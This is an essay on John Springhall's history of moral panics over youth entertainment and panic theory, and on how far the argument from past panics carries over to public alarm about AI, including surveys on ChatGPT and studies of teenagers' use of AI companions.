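# Springhall's history of youth-media moral panics and its use in arguments about AI

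## Springhall's book and the theory of moral panic

Many people who think fears of artificial intelligence (AI) are overblown argue from history. They say that earlier generations' fears about novels, films, comics and video games proved exaggerated, so the present alarm about AI is probably exaggerated too. The columnist Marie Boran makes a simple version of this argument in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026). After listing past scares over the first electronic computers, nanotechnology and genetically modified food, Boran predicts that columnists three decades from now will look back on a "Great AI Panic". In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) uses a similar history to argue that people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate badly, and that lawmakers facing AI should therefore mostly hold back. Dickinson explains the pattern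 partly through Stanley Cohen's sociological theory of moral panic. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, report that scholars increasingly describe public anxiety about AI as a moral panic.

A moral panic is an episode in which people define something as a threat to their society's values and react to it more strongly than the real danger warrants. *Youth, Popular Culture and Moral Panics* (1998), by John Springhall, Reader in History at the University of Ulster, traces a long series of these episodes in Britain and America between 1830 and 1996. The book is about commercial entertainment that adults expected to corrupt the young, a narrower subject than Boran's or Dickinson's.

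### Springhall's series and his thesis

Springhall begins with the penny gaffs, cheap and often makeshift theatres for working-class young people in Victorian cities. The next two chapters cover penny dreadfuls, cheap serials of crime, adventure or horror sold to Victorian boys. They deal first with the trade and its readers, then with how Victorians made the serials a scapegoat for juvenile crime. The chapters after that cover Hollywood gangster films and their censorship in the 1930s, and the campaigns against horror comics in the 1940s and 1950s. A last historical chapter, more of a postscript, covers "video nasties" (violent horror films on home video), television violence, gangsta rap and computer games.

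Springhall treats the long series of panics over popular culture as evidence in itself. According to the publisher's summary of his thesis, because these panics keep coming back, they reveal "a great deal more about adult anxieties" than about juvenile misbehaviour. These anxieties are fear of the future, fear of technological change and distress at the loss of moral certainty. The reasoning seems to be that if adults raised much the same alarm over a theatre, a serial, a film and a song, the particular effects of any one of them cannot explain much of the alarm. A historian who wants to explain it should therefore study the people who were alarmed.

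That inference is suggestive but not conclusive, since a recurring reaction may have a real cause that also recurs. Springhall had considered this in an earlier magazine article, *Horror Comics*, where he cites the criminologist Richard Sparks's suggestion that the historical cycle might express lasting conflicts between classes and between generations rather than persistent irrationality. On that reading, the adults are reacting to a real problem, even though they are wrong about the comic.

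### Cohen's study of the Mods and Rockers

The theory behind Springhall's title comes from the sociologist Stanley Cohen (1972), in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*. Cohen studied the British reaction to the Mods and the Rockers, two youth subcultures whose members skirmished at seaside resorts in the early 1960s. He was less interested in the skirmishes than in what everyone else made of them. As Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, explains, Cohen started from labelling theory, which holds that no act is deviant in itself and that sociologists should ask who gets to call it deviant. The theory also predicts that people who receive such a label will start living up to it. Cohen had trouble proving that the Mods and Rockers did. What he found more clearly was a regular pattern in the reaction, and he set it out in the opening paragraph of the book. Critcher later numbered its six steps:

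1. A condition, an episode, a person or a group comes to count as a threat to society's values and interests.
2. The mass media portray the threat in a stylised and stereotyped way.
3. Editors, bishops, politicians and other respectable people take up the moral defence.
4. Accredited experts announce their diagnoses and solutions.
5. The authorities devise ways of coping or, more often, fall back on ones they already have.
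6. The condition disappears, sinks from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible.

The Mods and Rockers were an example of all of this. Newspapers exaggerated who had done what, predicted worse to come, and turned the two names into symbols of menace; one editor described the incidents as "without parallel in English history". The two groups became what Cohen calls folk devils, figures who embody the threat and remind everyone else how not to behave. Moral entrepreneurs, people who campaign to have something recognised as a threat and controlled, pressed for action. Police, courts and politicians began to see evidence of the problem everywhere. Cohen interviewed members of the public singly and in groups, and found that they both absorbed the media's images and doubted them. Parliament strengthened a drugs bill it was already considering and passed a law on criminal damage. About five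 years later, hardly anyone was thinking about Mods or Rockers.

A panic can leave laws behind after the thing people feared has faded from view. According to Cohen, some panics survive only in folklore, while others change legal and social policy or even a society's idea of itself.

Cohen's step six is a poor basis for forecasting that a scare will blow over, because one of the outcomes he lists is that the condition deteriorates. In the introduction to the 2002 edition, he called his original answers about why panics end guesswork and offered four possibilities. The public may get bored. Fashions in worry may change. The danger may fizzle out, or campaigners may lose credibility after too many false alarms. Or people may accept the information and absorb it into ordinary life. Only the third possibility gives any reason to think that the alarm was mistaken, so the end of a panic is weak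 evidence about the size of the harm.

Not every public worry becomes a moral panic. Cohen lists computer hackers and cloning among those that had some features of a panic but never fully became one. He examines one failed panic at length, the reaction to the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager whom a group of white youths stabbed in London in 1993. A public inquiry blamed institutional racism in the police for the botched investigation. Cohen argues that a successful panic needs a soft target with little power to answer back, a victim with whom most people identify, and a consensus that the evil reaches beyond the case at hand. The Lawrence case lacked all three. The police could deny or play down the charges, and they were poorly suited to the role of folk devils.

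### Five criteria, and two that Garland adds

Cohen describes how a panic unfolds. In 1994 the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed five criteria that an episode must meet to count as a panic. The first is heightened *concern* about some group's behaviour, which a researcher can look for in opinion polls, press coverage and lobbying. The second is *hostility* towards the group, which is treated as an enemy of respectable society. The third is some *consensus*, across society or a good part of it, that the threat is real and serious. The fourth is *disproportion*, meaning more concern than the objective harm would justify. The fifth is *volatility*, meaning that the panic flares up and subsides quickly.

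These criteria do not carry equal weight, because the concept, in the authors' words, "rests on disproportionality". A justified public outcry over a dangerous drug could show concern, hostility and consensus, and could come and go within a year, but it would not be a moral panic if the concern matched the harm. Identifying a moral panic therefore requires comparing the alarm with the damage, which can be very hard to do.

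The criminologist David Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, finds the checklist useful but thinks it omits two elements of Cohen's original idea. One is the moral dimension, especially the soul-searching that accompanies these episodes. The other is the sense that the conduct is a symptom of a wider decline, which people express by saying "It's not just this" and listing other things they think are wrong.

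Garland's example is the reaction to a run of fatal shootings in London in early 2007. Several of the victims were boys in their mid-teens. Tony Blair, then prime minister, urged people not to overreact and insisted that the tragedy was not a metaphor for the state of British society, but Alan Duncan, an opposition spokesman, said Britain needed to be "recivilized". As evidence, he said that the British were the fattest nation in the European Union, the most burgled and the worst at languages, and had the worst childhood allergies. Police figures at the time showed murders and gun crime falling.

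Garland thinks such lists reveal an underlying fear that a cherished way of life is in danger, a view close to Springhall's. This also helps explain why a parliament would debate something as slight as a horror comic, since people saw the comic as a sign of that larger danger. A scare over contaminated food might meet all five of Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria, with a careless manufacturer as the enemy, and still lack the two elements Garland considers essential.

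### Drotner's media panic

The concept of folk devils does not fit the history of entertainment well. Goode and Ben-Yehuda treat them as essential to a moral panic, but people who worry about a film or a game often see the work itself as the danger and its audience as victims. The media scholar Kirsten Drotner adapted Cohen's theory to such cases with the term *media panic*, meaning a moral panic about a new medium. Her version, as Critcher sets it out in a chapter of Nicholas and O'Malley's *Moral Panics, Social Fears, and the Media*, does not include folk devils.

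Drotner gives a media panic several marks. The media both start the discussion and carry it. The tone is emotional and the verdict polarised, so that the new medium is either good or bad, and usually bad. Adults do the talking, and they talk chiefly about children and young people. Many of the campaigners have a professional stake in the matter, as librarians, cultural critics or academics. The discussion also has the shape of a story, in three phases:

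- It begins, often, with a single case that catapults the issue into public view.
- It peaks with some public or professional intervention.
- It then ends or fades out, with the problem apparently resolved.

Her main evidence comes from nineteenth-century popular literature and early twentieth-century film, with some reference to comics in the 1950s and computers in the 1990s. Critcher makes the broader claim that reactions to every new medium of the twentieth century, from film and radio to computer games and the internet, focused on the young. Critics occasionally worried about women instead, for example that cinema would distract them from their domestic role.

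Drotner also identifies three assumptions that critics of new media share. They believe that high and low culture are opposites, with reason and tradition on the side of the high, that a medium affects its audience directly and immediately, and that children are the most easily harmed. The proposed remedies have changed more than these assumptions. Early campaigners wanted censorship, later ones hoped that exposure to good books and films would drive out the bad, and more recent ones have trusted consumers to choose well. The participants seem to remember little of earlier panics. "Every new panic develops as if it was the first time," Drotner writes. Michael Pickering, who reviewed Springhall's book, likewise took "historical amnesia" to be its real target.

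Disproportion is not one of Drotner's marks. The marks describe how a debate looks, and a debate could have all of them even if the medium was harming children. The claim that the reaction is excessive comes from the broader concept of moral panic, and anyone who applies the label still has to support that claim.

### What the label leaves open

Cohen says that calling something a moral panic means people have exaggerated its extent or importance, either in absolute terms or compared with more serious problems. It does not imply that the thing never happened or that the reaction is pure fantasy. Garland adds that the underlying problem may be serious, trivial or imaginary. He considers the British scare over satanic child abuse in the early 1990s a complete delusion, but the street robberies behind the "mugging" panic of the 1970s were real and injured people.

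Springhall was uneasy about the term for a related reason. He described "moral panic" as a deflating phrase that social scientists use to condescend to the excitements of ordinary people, who may be right to worry about problems such as rising crime. He also thought that treating each new crisis as another moral panic risked losing sight of what was new in it, including new technology. This caution bears directly on the use of such histories to judge AI, which none of them covers.

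That use depends on two ideas from the study of forecasting. A *reference class* is the set of past cases with which someone compares a new case to predict its outcome. A *base rate* is the share of those cases that turned out a given way. Suppose the fire alarm in a block of flats has gone off forty times, thirty-eight times because of burnt toast and twice because of a real fire. The forty alarms are the reference class, and the base rate of real fires is 5 per cent. A resident who hears the alarm at breakfast has good reason to expect burnt toast. If it goes off at three in the morning, when nobody is cooking, other night-time alarms are a better reference class, and the 5 per cent figure could be badly misleading.

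People who argue from past scares to AI are making a base-rate argument, usually without numbers, and they use different reference classes. Springhall's cases are entertainment for young people. Dickinson includes these but adds the printing press and the elevator. Boran's list includes self-replicating nanomachines and modified crops but no books, films or games.

Moral panics are exaggerated by definition, so a useful base rate for how often alarms are exaggerated has to come from a count of all alarms, including those that proved sound. Garland describes one that did. Philip Jenkins, who had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown, began a book on internet child pornography expecting to debunk another. He concluded that the problem was real, that it was worse than most people could imagine, and that the public had neglected it.

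## The panics Springhall describes and how they ended

In nearly every episode Springhall describes, adults said that some entertainment was turning children into criminals. Sometimes later evidence contradicted the charge, and sometimes the charge turned out partly right because there was a real but smaller or different harm. Most often nobody produced good evidence either way, so anyone counting past false alarms has to decide whether to include those untested charges.

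### Penny gaffs

Penny gaffs spread through working-class districts from the 1830s, in converted shops, barns and sheds. A typical one held about two hundred people, mostly boys between eight and sixteen. The show lasted around 45 minutes and mixed comic songs, pantomime, burlesque and melodrama. The actors seldom followed a script, and the audience joined in.

William Harrison Ainsworth's novel *Jack Sheppard* added to the alarm, though no single event started it. The novel, about an eighteenth-century thief who kept breaking out of jail, began to appear in instalments in 1839. Rebecca Nesvet notes in a 2026 essay for The Victorian Web that four London stage versions opened before the serial had finished. In 1840 a valet named Courvoisier murdered his employer, Lord William Russell, and reportedly blamed the story.

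Clergymen, magistrates and journalists accused the gaffs of teaching theft and indecency. They based this on their own visits to the shows and on statements from young prisoners, who had an incentive to blame the theatres. By 1868 the complaint had reached the House of Commons. Springhall, in *Victorian Video Nasties*, quotes the Conservative MP J. G. Hubbard, who called juvenile crime "largely attributable to the spread of cheap publications and theatrical representations".

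Police raided unlicensed gaffs, which also lost their audience to music halls and later to cinemas. Nobody seems to have compared boys who went to gaffs with equally poor boys who did not. Even the rise in juvenile crime is uncertain. Court changes around mid-century, including an Act of 1855, let magistrates try more petty thefts without a jury, which may have brought more children to court even if no more of them were stealing.

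### Penny dreadfuls and the Coombes murder

The serials that alarmed Hubbard were long and cheap. Springhall (2010), in *The 'Penny Dreadful'*, describes the most notorious penny dreadful, *The Wild Boys of London* (1864–66), which ran to 103 weekly parts and about 800,000 words. In one scene, a street boy recommends a story in which "somebody's killed every week, and it's only a penny". His friend Dick repeats the case against dreadfuls, replying that his mother thinks such books have a bad influence.

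By the 1880s teachers, clergymen and magazine writers were blaming these serials for robbery, suicide and murder. According to an essay on The Victorian Web, some said the stories glamorised crime and others that they made working-class boys discontented with their lot. Francis Hitchman, writing in *The Quarterly Review* in 1890, complained of a "literature of rascaldom" that had helped to fill the prisons. The usual evidence was that a boy who had committed a crime also read dreadfuls. According to the reference entry *Penny Dreadfuls*, lawyers made the same connection in well-publicised trials of children accused of offences from burglary to assault.

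The best-known case came in 1895. On 17 July the body of Emily Coombes was found in the bedroom of her house in east London, where she lived with her sons Robert, aged 13, and Nathaniel, aged 12. Robert had stabbed her nine days earlier while their father, a ship's steward, was at sea. In the days between, the boys had watched cricket at Lord's. According to the blog of the retailer Recollections, police found a collection of penny dreadfuls in the parlour, and these became evidence at the inquest. The coroner's jury asked Parliament to act against such literature. *The Speaker*, a weekly, described that year a "half-witted boy", very probably Robert, who had read a great many dreadfuls and killed his mother.

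There were other explanations for the killing. Robert said that his mother had beaten Nathaniel and that the brothers had planned it together. At the Old Bailey, doctors described Robert's violent headaches and bouts of excitement, and the jury found him guilty but insane. He went to Broadmoor, the criminal lunatic asylum, which released him in 1912. In *The Wicked Boy* (2016), Kate Summerscale reconstructed the case, traced him to Australia and found that he had served as a stretcher-bearer at Gallipoli.

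The serials may have influenced Robert, but finding them in the house was very weak evidence that they did. Dreadfuls sold in enormous numbers to boys of his age and class, so the police could have found a similar pile in thousands of homes where no murder had taken place. Some Victorians saw this problem. Thomas Wright pointed out in 1881 that "there were robberies by errand boys when penny dreadfuls were not," and *Punch* invented a "Pernicious Story Punishment Act" to mock the campaigners.

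The boys' own letters give a different picture. Epoch Magazine looked at the letters page of *Boys of England*, a cheap weekly, and found readers asking about the normal height for their age, how to join the Navy and how to improve their handwriting. The boys who wrote to the editor may not have been typical, though.

The panic over penny dreadfuls faded without a general ban, and boys went on reading much the same kind of story. Police did stop a reissue of *The Wild Boys of London* in the 1870s. Reformers put their hopes in wholesome rival papers, which one publisher called "penny delightfuls". The press owner Alfred Harmsworth undercut the dreadfuls with halfpenny papers that he advertised as healthy reading, though A. A. Milne later joked that these were more dreadful still. Harmsworth dominated the market until the 1920s, when the Dundee publisher D. C. Thomson overtook him. Patton,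 in *Penny Dreadfuls*, still sees traces of the old sensationalism in Thomson's boys' papers.

### Gangster films

The gangster film flourished once films had sound, with *Little Caesar* and *The Public Enemy* in 1931 and *Scarface* in 1932. Critics feared that boys would imitate heroes who got rich by shooting people. Film also seemed more dangerous than print. In 1909 an American philosophy professor, quoted in Critcher's *Screen Savers*, had argued that a dime novel could take a boy no further than his own imagination, while a moving picture forced new things on him.

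This time a private foundation, the Payne Fund, paid for systematic research in the form of a large set of American studies of films and young people. In one, Herbert Blumer and Philip Hauser (1933) concluded that films had played a significant part in the criminal careers of about 10 per cent of the male offenders they studied and 25 per cent of the female ones. Their evidence came largely from offenders' own accounts, so it could not show what the same people would have done without films. Critcher reads the studies as finding that films did more good than harm, and says that Henry Forman's popular summary misrepresented them as an indictment.

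The American film industry had adopted a set of moral rules, the Hays Code, in 1930, but studios often ignored it. In 1934 the Catholic Legion of Decency threatened boycotts, and the studios began to enforce the code strictly. They kept making crime films but made lawmen the heroes. James Cagney, the star of *The Public Enemy*, played a federal agent in *G Men* in 1935. The code lasted until the late 1960s.

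British censors had their own list of forbidden subjects, which included "methods of crime open to imitation" and breaking bottles on men's heads. In 1916 Herbert Samuel, the Home Secretary, said that chief constables blamed films for much of the recent increase in juvenile delinquency. But in 1932, when he was Home Secretary again, he told the Commons that his advisers thought there would probably be more crime if the cinema had never existed. Both times he relied on the opinions of officials, which were not based on controlled comparisons. The charge against gangster films remains unproven. Early cinemas did have one real danger, fire, and Parliament passed a licensing law in 1909 to deal with it.

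### Crime and horror comics

By the late 1940s American children could buy comics full of murder for ten cents. In *'Horror Comic' Panic*, Springhall presents these comics as a new form of commercial culture that was replacing the "pulps", cheap magazines of detective and adventure stories. The leading campaigner against the comics was Fredric Wertham, a psychiatrist who ran a low-cost clinic in Harlem. In popular magazines from 1948, and in his 1954 book *Seduction of the Innocent*, he argued that comics taught children how to commit crimes, hardened them to cruelty and confused them about sex.

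Wertham's evidence was mainly clinical. He interviewed troubled children, found that they read comics, and reported what they said about them. But surveys at the time found that around nine in ten American children read comics, so most children in a clinic for delinquents would have been comic readers whether or not comics caused delinquency. As early as 1949, the sociologist Frederic Thrasher wrote an article on whether comics were a cause of delinquency or a scapegoat, and found no adequate research behind Wertham's claims.

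A Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency opened hearings on comics in New York on 21 April 1954. Richard Clendenen, the subcommittee's staff director, began by showing the senators examples. Wertham testified that afternoon, and so did William Gaines, whose company EC published some of the goriest titles. Senator Estes Kefauver held up an EC cover showing a man with an axe holding a woman's severed head, and asked Gaines whether he thought it was in good taste. Gaines said that it was, for a horror comic, but that it would have been in bad taste if the artist had drawn the head a little higher so that blood dripped from the neck. Newspapers reported the exchange, which hurt the industry.

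In October 1954, before Congress could act, the publishers' new trade association adopted the Comics Code, which banned the words "horror" and "terror" from titles, prohibited vampires, ghouls and werewolves, and required that good always defeat evil. The code had no legal force, but many wholesalers would not carry a comic without its seal. Gaines gave up his horror titles and turned another comic, *Mad*, into a magazine, which put it outside the code. In its 1955 report, the subcommittee left the matter to the industry and did not recommend a federal ban. It did not treat the causal question as settled either. It argued that the country should not take the risk of feeding its children so much crime and horror, an argument that does not depend on proof of harm.

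The British campaign against the comics brought together teachers, churches and members of the Communist Party. Martin Barker showed in *A Haunt of Fears* (1984) that the Communists at first objected to the comics largely because they were American. The campaign led to the Children and Young Persons (Harmful Publications) Act 1955, which prosecutors have hardly ever used. The Act made it an offence to publish picture stories of crime, cruelty or horror that would tend to corrupt a child.

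Wertham's case looked weaker still after the Library of Congress opened his papers in 2010. Carol Tilley, a historian of comics and children's reading, compared his notes with the book and published the results in 2012. She found that he had altered or invented parts of his evidence. In one passage he combined two teenage boys, who were in a sexual relationship with each other, into one patient whose fantasies he linked to Batman and Robin. He left out that the pair had found Tarzan and the Sub-Mariner more exciting. In other cases he omitted troubles in a child's life that were a more obvious explanation than comics.

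Tilley's work discredits the most influential evidence against comics, but it does not show that comics were harmless, since a dishonest argument can have a true conclusion. A better reason to doubt Wertham's larger claim is that juvenile arrests in America kept rising after the code cleared horror comics from the newsstands. If comics had been a leading cause of delinquency, their removal should have made a visible difference. Comics may still have pushed a few vulnerable children towards violence, but no one at the time ran a study that could have shown whether they did.

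### Video nasties, television, rap and games

Home video reached Britain before any law required censors to classify tapes, so in the early 1980s children could watch films that no cinema would have shown them. Newspapers and the campaigner Mary Whitehouse demanded action against "video nasties" such as *The Driller Killer*. In 1983 an unofficial parliamentary inquiry announced that about 40 per cent of six-year-olds had seen one. The researchers Guy Cumberbatch and Paul Bates then gave eleven-year-olds a similar questionnaire that included some made-up titles, and 68 per cent claimed to have seen at least one of these. Parliament passed the Video Recordings Act in 1984 anyway, and the censors began classifying tapes.

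The fear returned in 1993, after two ten-year-old boys killed two-year-old James Bulger. The trial judge suggested that violent videos might be part of the explanation, and newspapers focused on *Child's Play 3*, which the father of one of the boys had rented. Police found no evidence that either boy had watched it. McRobbie (1994) writes in *Folk Devils Fight Back* that the debate at first covered family breakdown, crimes by children and police powers, but that by the time of the trial ministers and the media had reduced it to a denunciation of evil.

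Rap was a different case because some of the violence in its lyrics was real. In America, the activist C. Delores Tucker and the former education secretary William Bennett campaigned against gangsta rap, and in 1995 Time Warner sold its share of Interscope, a leading rap label. In Britain, *Guns n' Rappers* (Zylinska, 2004) quotes a 2003 article that traced much of the country's "gun culture" to American rappers. An essay from the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies accepts that Britain was in a moral panic about gangsta rap, knives and hoodies, but adds that people in some neighbourhoods did live in fear of gangs. But the existence of gangs isn't evidence that rap created them. America's murder rate fell by more than 40 per cent between 1991 and 2000, while rap was becoming some of the most popular music in the country.

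Researchers have studied television and computer games far more than any of the earlier entertainments. Critcher cites a 2004 review by the psychologist Craig Anderson, who concluded that violent games increase aggressive thoughts, feelings and behaviour. Anderson called one result alarming because the effect was larger than that of passive smoking at work on lung cancer. His comparison is about the strength of the two statistical relationships, not about whether a rise in aggression is as serious as cancer.

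Later studies suggest that any effect of violent games on aggression is small. In 2018 Anna Prescott and colleagues combined 24 studies that had followed young people over time, and found that those who played violent games became slightly more physically aggressive. A year later Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein found no link between violent games and aggression in about a thousand British teenagers, using an analysis plan they had registered in advance. In 2020 the American Psychological Association accepted a small link between violent games and acts such as yelling and pushing, but said there was too little evidence to blame games for violent crime. Researchers who study television violence have had a similar dispute over small effects. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, campaigners blamed the game *Doom*, which the killers had played. Springhall, whose book had come out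 the year before, later wrote a chapter for Krinsky's *Moral panics over contemporary children and youth* (2016) on the search for causes after school shootings.

| Episode | What followed | How the charge stands |
|---|---|---|
| Penny gaffs | Police raids; audiences moved to other amusements | Never shown true |
| Penny dreadfuls | No general ban; cheaper rivals took the market | Never shown true |
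| Gangster films | Strict enforcement of the Hays Code from 1934 | Never shown true |
| Crime and horror comics | Comics Code, 1954; British Act, 1955 | Key evidence shown false; larger claim doubtful; smaller one untested |
| Video nasties | Video Recordings Act, 1984 | Viewing figures discredited; harm never shown |
| Television violence | US law of 1996 requiring a blocking chip, which applied to all new sets of 13 inches or larger from January 2000 | Perhaps partly right about minor aggression |
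| Gangsta rap | Warning labels; Time Warner's sale | Gang violence real; rap never shown to cause it |
| Computer games | Age ratings | Perhaps partly right about minor aggression; no good evidence on violent crime |

Most of these panics faded after a new rule or a change in the market, and hardly any ended because someone had shown the entertainment to be safe.

### How well the cases fit, and how reviewers received the book

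In his chapter for Nicholas and O'Malley, Critcher tested the panic models on cases from Springhall and two other British historians. He decided that Drotner's model of a media panic needed revising before it could cover every new medium. He is stricter in *Screen Savers*, where he names only comics in the 1950s and video nasties in the 1980s as "real moral panics" about new media.

Critcher thinks the American campaign over film came close to Cohen's model, because a confident religious lobby quickly won harsh rules and met little resistance. For Britain, he cites the historian Sarah Smith, who denies that the reaction to children's cinemagoing in the 1930s was a classic moral panic. The debate went on for decades, many participants thought films were harmless or even good for children, and there was a real need to decide which films children could see.

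Video games were regulated most firmly in countries where the alarm was quieter. America had all the conditions for a panic, but its constitutional protection of free speech blocked most legal controls. Calmer countries added games to the systems they already had for regulating films and videos. Critcher therefore places moral panics within "moral regulation", the continuous argument in any society over whose conduct needs controlling and who gets to control it. On this view, a panic is an extreme form of that ordinary argument, and a new rule does not by itself show that people panicked.

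Reviewers generally liked the book. One reviewer quoted by the publisher called it "minutely researched, provocative and long-overdue", though publishers usually quote only praise. The critic Terry Eagleton was also favourable in Times Higher Education's *Cambridge in spite of Cambridge* (1999). He added that most of the condemned entertainments were morally orthodox and politically conservative, and that the Victorian middle class made large profits from the things it denounced. His reservation was about the wider field, where he warned that academics who think mass culture can do little wrong are a comfort to the people who get rich from it.

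It is also unclear what belongs in the series. Nesvet observes in her Victorian Web essay that Springhall gives six definitions of "penny dreadful" that barely agree. The term dates only from about 1869 and began as an insult. Much Victorian penny fiction was family reading that neither its publishers nor its readers thought dreadful. Critics applied the label to publications that worried them, and later collectors, remembering what they had read as boys, helped turn it into a genre. Cheap fiction that alarmed nobody was largely left out of the history.

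## How the argument is applied to AI, and how well AI fits the pattern

Writers who apply this history to AI seldom spell out every step. A strong version of the argument would go like this:

1. For two centuries, new entertainments and technologies have set off public alarms in which similar people made similar charges.
2. Where anyone has been able to check, the harm usually turned out to be much smaller than people had predicted.
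3. The alarms owed more to adults' anxieties, and to what newspapers, politicians and campaigners stood to gain, than to evidence of harm.
4. The alarm about AI resembles the earlier alarms in these respects.
5. Nobody has produced evidence about AI itself that is strong enough to set it apart.
6. So the alarm about AI is probably exaggerated too, and lawmakers should not act on it without better evidence.

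The conclusion is only probable, and it allows that AI does some harm. The third step matters because it explains the repeated false alarms. If adults in 1954 would have objected to almost anything new that their children loved, their objections were a poor guide to whether comics were harmful, and the same may be true of similar objections to chatbots. The second step is weaker than it looks because hardly anyone tested the charges in most of Springhall's cases.

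### Who makes the argument, and what they conclude

The most direct version of the argument comes from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes donations from technology companies. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023), Grady and Castro describe a "tech panic cycle" with four stages. In "Trusting Beginnings", few people know the technology and fear is low. In "Rising Panic", campaigners, threatened industries, politicians and journalists spread fear until it peaks. In "Deflating Fears", the public gets used to the technology and finds it useful. In "Moving On", the old fears look ridiculous and the campaigners turn to something newer. Grady and Castro trace the cycle through printed books, recorded sound and film. In spring 2023 they placed generative AI in the second stage and advised lawmakers to pause all new rules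 aimed at it until the fourth.

The cycle does not allow for an alarm that turns out to be right. A lawmaker could recognise the fourth stage only by seeing that people had stopped worrying, so anyone who followed the advice would put off rules on a real harm while the public was still worried about it. Grady and Castro do concede that some past worries were legitimate and that some harms never arrived because society and markets adapted.

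Their history is also imprecise in places. They say musicians had no reason to fear losing their jobs to recordings, but talking pictures put thousands of cinema musicians out of work. They quote Henry Forman's book on children and films as a sign that opinion was softening, but according to Critcher, this popular summary turned mixed findings into an indictment.

Dickinson covers a longer period and is more interested in law. He begins with the Catholic Church, which first praised printing as a "divine art" and later drew up an index of forbidden books. His later examples include a Brooklyn newspaper's 1899 warning that magazines were spreading a "brain-rot contagion", and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The Church's fear of printing was well founded, since, as Dickinson himself relates, the press helped Protestants break its authority.

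Dickinson's case for restraint, however, does not depend on the fears being false. He objects to rules written for one technology because legislators know too little when they write them, large companies shape them, and they go out of date. He would rather have judges apply general law on negligence, defamation and consumer protection. "Fraud is still fraud," he writes. "Harm is still harm." On this view, a family could sue a chatbot company without an AI statute. The approach works less well for harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards.

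Groups that work on child safety draw a milder conclusion. ConnectSafely warns in *Fears of Generative AI Reminiscent of Past Moral Panics* that a panic can lead people to guard against unlikely dangers and neglect more likely ones, especially those facing vulnerable people. Magid (2024) adds in *They Built What?!* that promoters' hype is as old as the panics, and finds both in the talk about generative AI.

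Writers who apply the argument to AI seldom mention Springhall. Dickinson takes the theory of panics from Cohen and Drotner. *The Last Moral Panic*, a December 2025 essay by Greco and Brown on whether the concept is adequate for AI, does not list him in its references. Grady and Castro cite two of his articles, one from 1990 on penny dreadfuls and one from 1998 on gangster films, but not *Youth, Popular Culture and Moral Panics*. They use the articles for facts about film censorship and the working-class readers of *The Wild Boys of London*, and do not discuss his thesis about adult anxiety or his doubts about the term "moral panic".

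### Why the research keeps starting again

The psychologist Amy Orben criticises technology panics without claiming that technology is harmless. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) opens with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who reported in 1941 that more than half the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Researchers have since asked nearly the same questions about television, video games and social media. Orben compares these researchers to Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push a boulder uphill for ever.

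Her cycle also has four stages. People become worried about a new technology, usually on behalf of the young. Politicians gain credit by taking up the worry, but leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they cannot build on earlier research on the last one. They first ask whether the technology as a whole harms children as a whole, and only later ask which children, which content, and whether troubled children seek the technology out. By then a newer technology has arrived, money and attention move to it, and researchers start again with the same crude first question.

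Orben argues that this leaves policymakers without usable evidence when they need it, which delays the measures that would make technologies benefit society. This counts against using the history as simple reassurance. In her account, people moved on to new worries before research on the earlier ones was finished, so the fact that those worries faded tells us little about whether the technologies did any damage.

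### Was there a panic about ChatGPT?

If new technologies reliably set off panics, ChatGPT should have set one off. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, looked for one by surveying a panel of Dutch adults four times between January and October 2023, starting with 1,212 usable respondents and ending with 750. Respondents rated how much ChatGPT would affect society, and whether it would make society better or worse. The researchers also collected 2,056 news articles from the same ten months and used a language model to classify each sentence about ChatGPT as positive, negative or neutral. They then combined each person's reading habits with what the outlets they read had published, to see whether the coverage changed people's minds.

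The researchers expected attention to grow and opinion to become more negative. Awareness of ChatGPT rose quickly, to almost 90 per cent, and heavier news readers heard of it sooner. But coverage peaked and then declined, its tone stayed stable overall, and the share of negative sentences fell. The public came to expect a slightly smaller and slightly better effect on society. Reading more negative coverage had no detectable effect on people's views. The researchers concluded that there was no sign of a moral panic in the press or among the public.

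This is good evidence against the idea that panic follows automatically from a famous new technology. It covers only one country and one product, though, and the respondents were adults with an average age of about 53. Dubèl and colleagues suggest that journalists and governments may have learned to react more calmly, or that ChatGPT seemed to threaten skilled workers more than vulnerable people. They also suggest that a panic could still form once effects on children become more apparent.

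Opinion in late 2026 looks less relaxed, at least in America. The polling centre AP-NORC titled its report on an October 2026 survey *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The survey cannot show that people changed their minds after 2023, because AP-NORC asked a different question in a different country. It also does not establish a panic, since a person can calmly think that a technology is moving too fast.

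There is some evidence of hostility, one of Goode and Ben-Yehuda's five criteria for a moral panic. Luccioni and LaCroix describe students booing mentions of AI at graduation ceremonies, and activists who threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam. However, much of the opposition to data centres is about their use of electricity, water and land, which is local and measurable. Volatility, another of the criteria, is missing so far, because the worry has not subsided four years after ChatGPT appeared.

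### Young people and AI companions

The worries that most resemble Springhall's cases concern the effects of AI products on young users. Parents and campaigners fear that teenagers will prefer chatbots to friends, pick up bad ideas from them, or come to harm. The people alarmed are mostly adults, the supposed victims are young, and the product is a cheap and absorbing pastime. According to Luccioni and LaCroix, public fears about AI companions centre on isolation and the replacement of human relationships, even when studies find that the early fears were exaggerated.

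It is hard to tell whether chatbots make teenagers lonely by drawing them away from other people, or whether lonely teenagers turn to chatbots. *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* (2025), a study that draws partly on teenagers' Reddit posts, quotes a teenager who found a bot easier to talk to because real people "just dismiss my feelings". This teenager's friends and family had been dismissive before the bot became a comfort. The study warns that such users may then lose social skills and withdraw further, so both explanations could be true of the same person.

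Experiments could help to separate them. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. Heavier users ended up lonelier, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so even this trial could not show that heavy use caused their loneliness. It also included no children.

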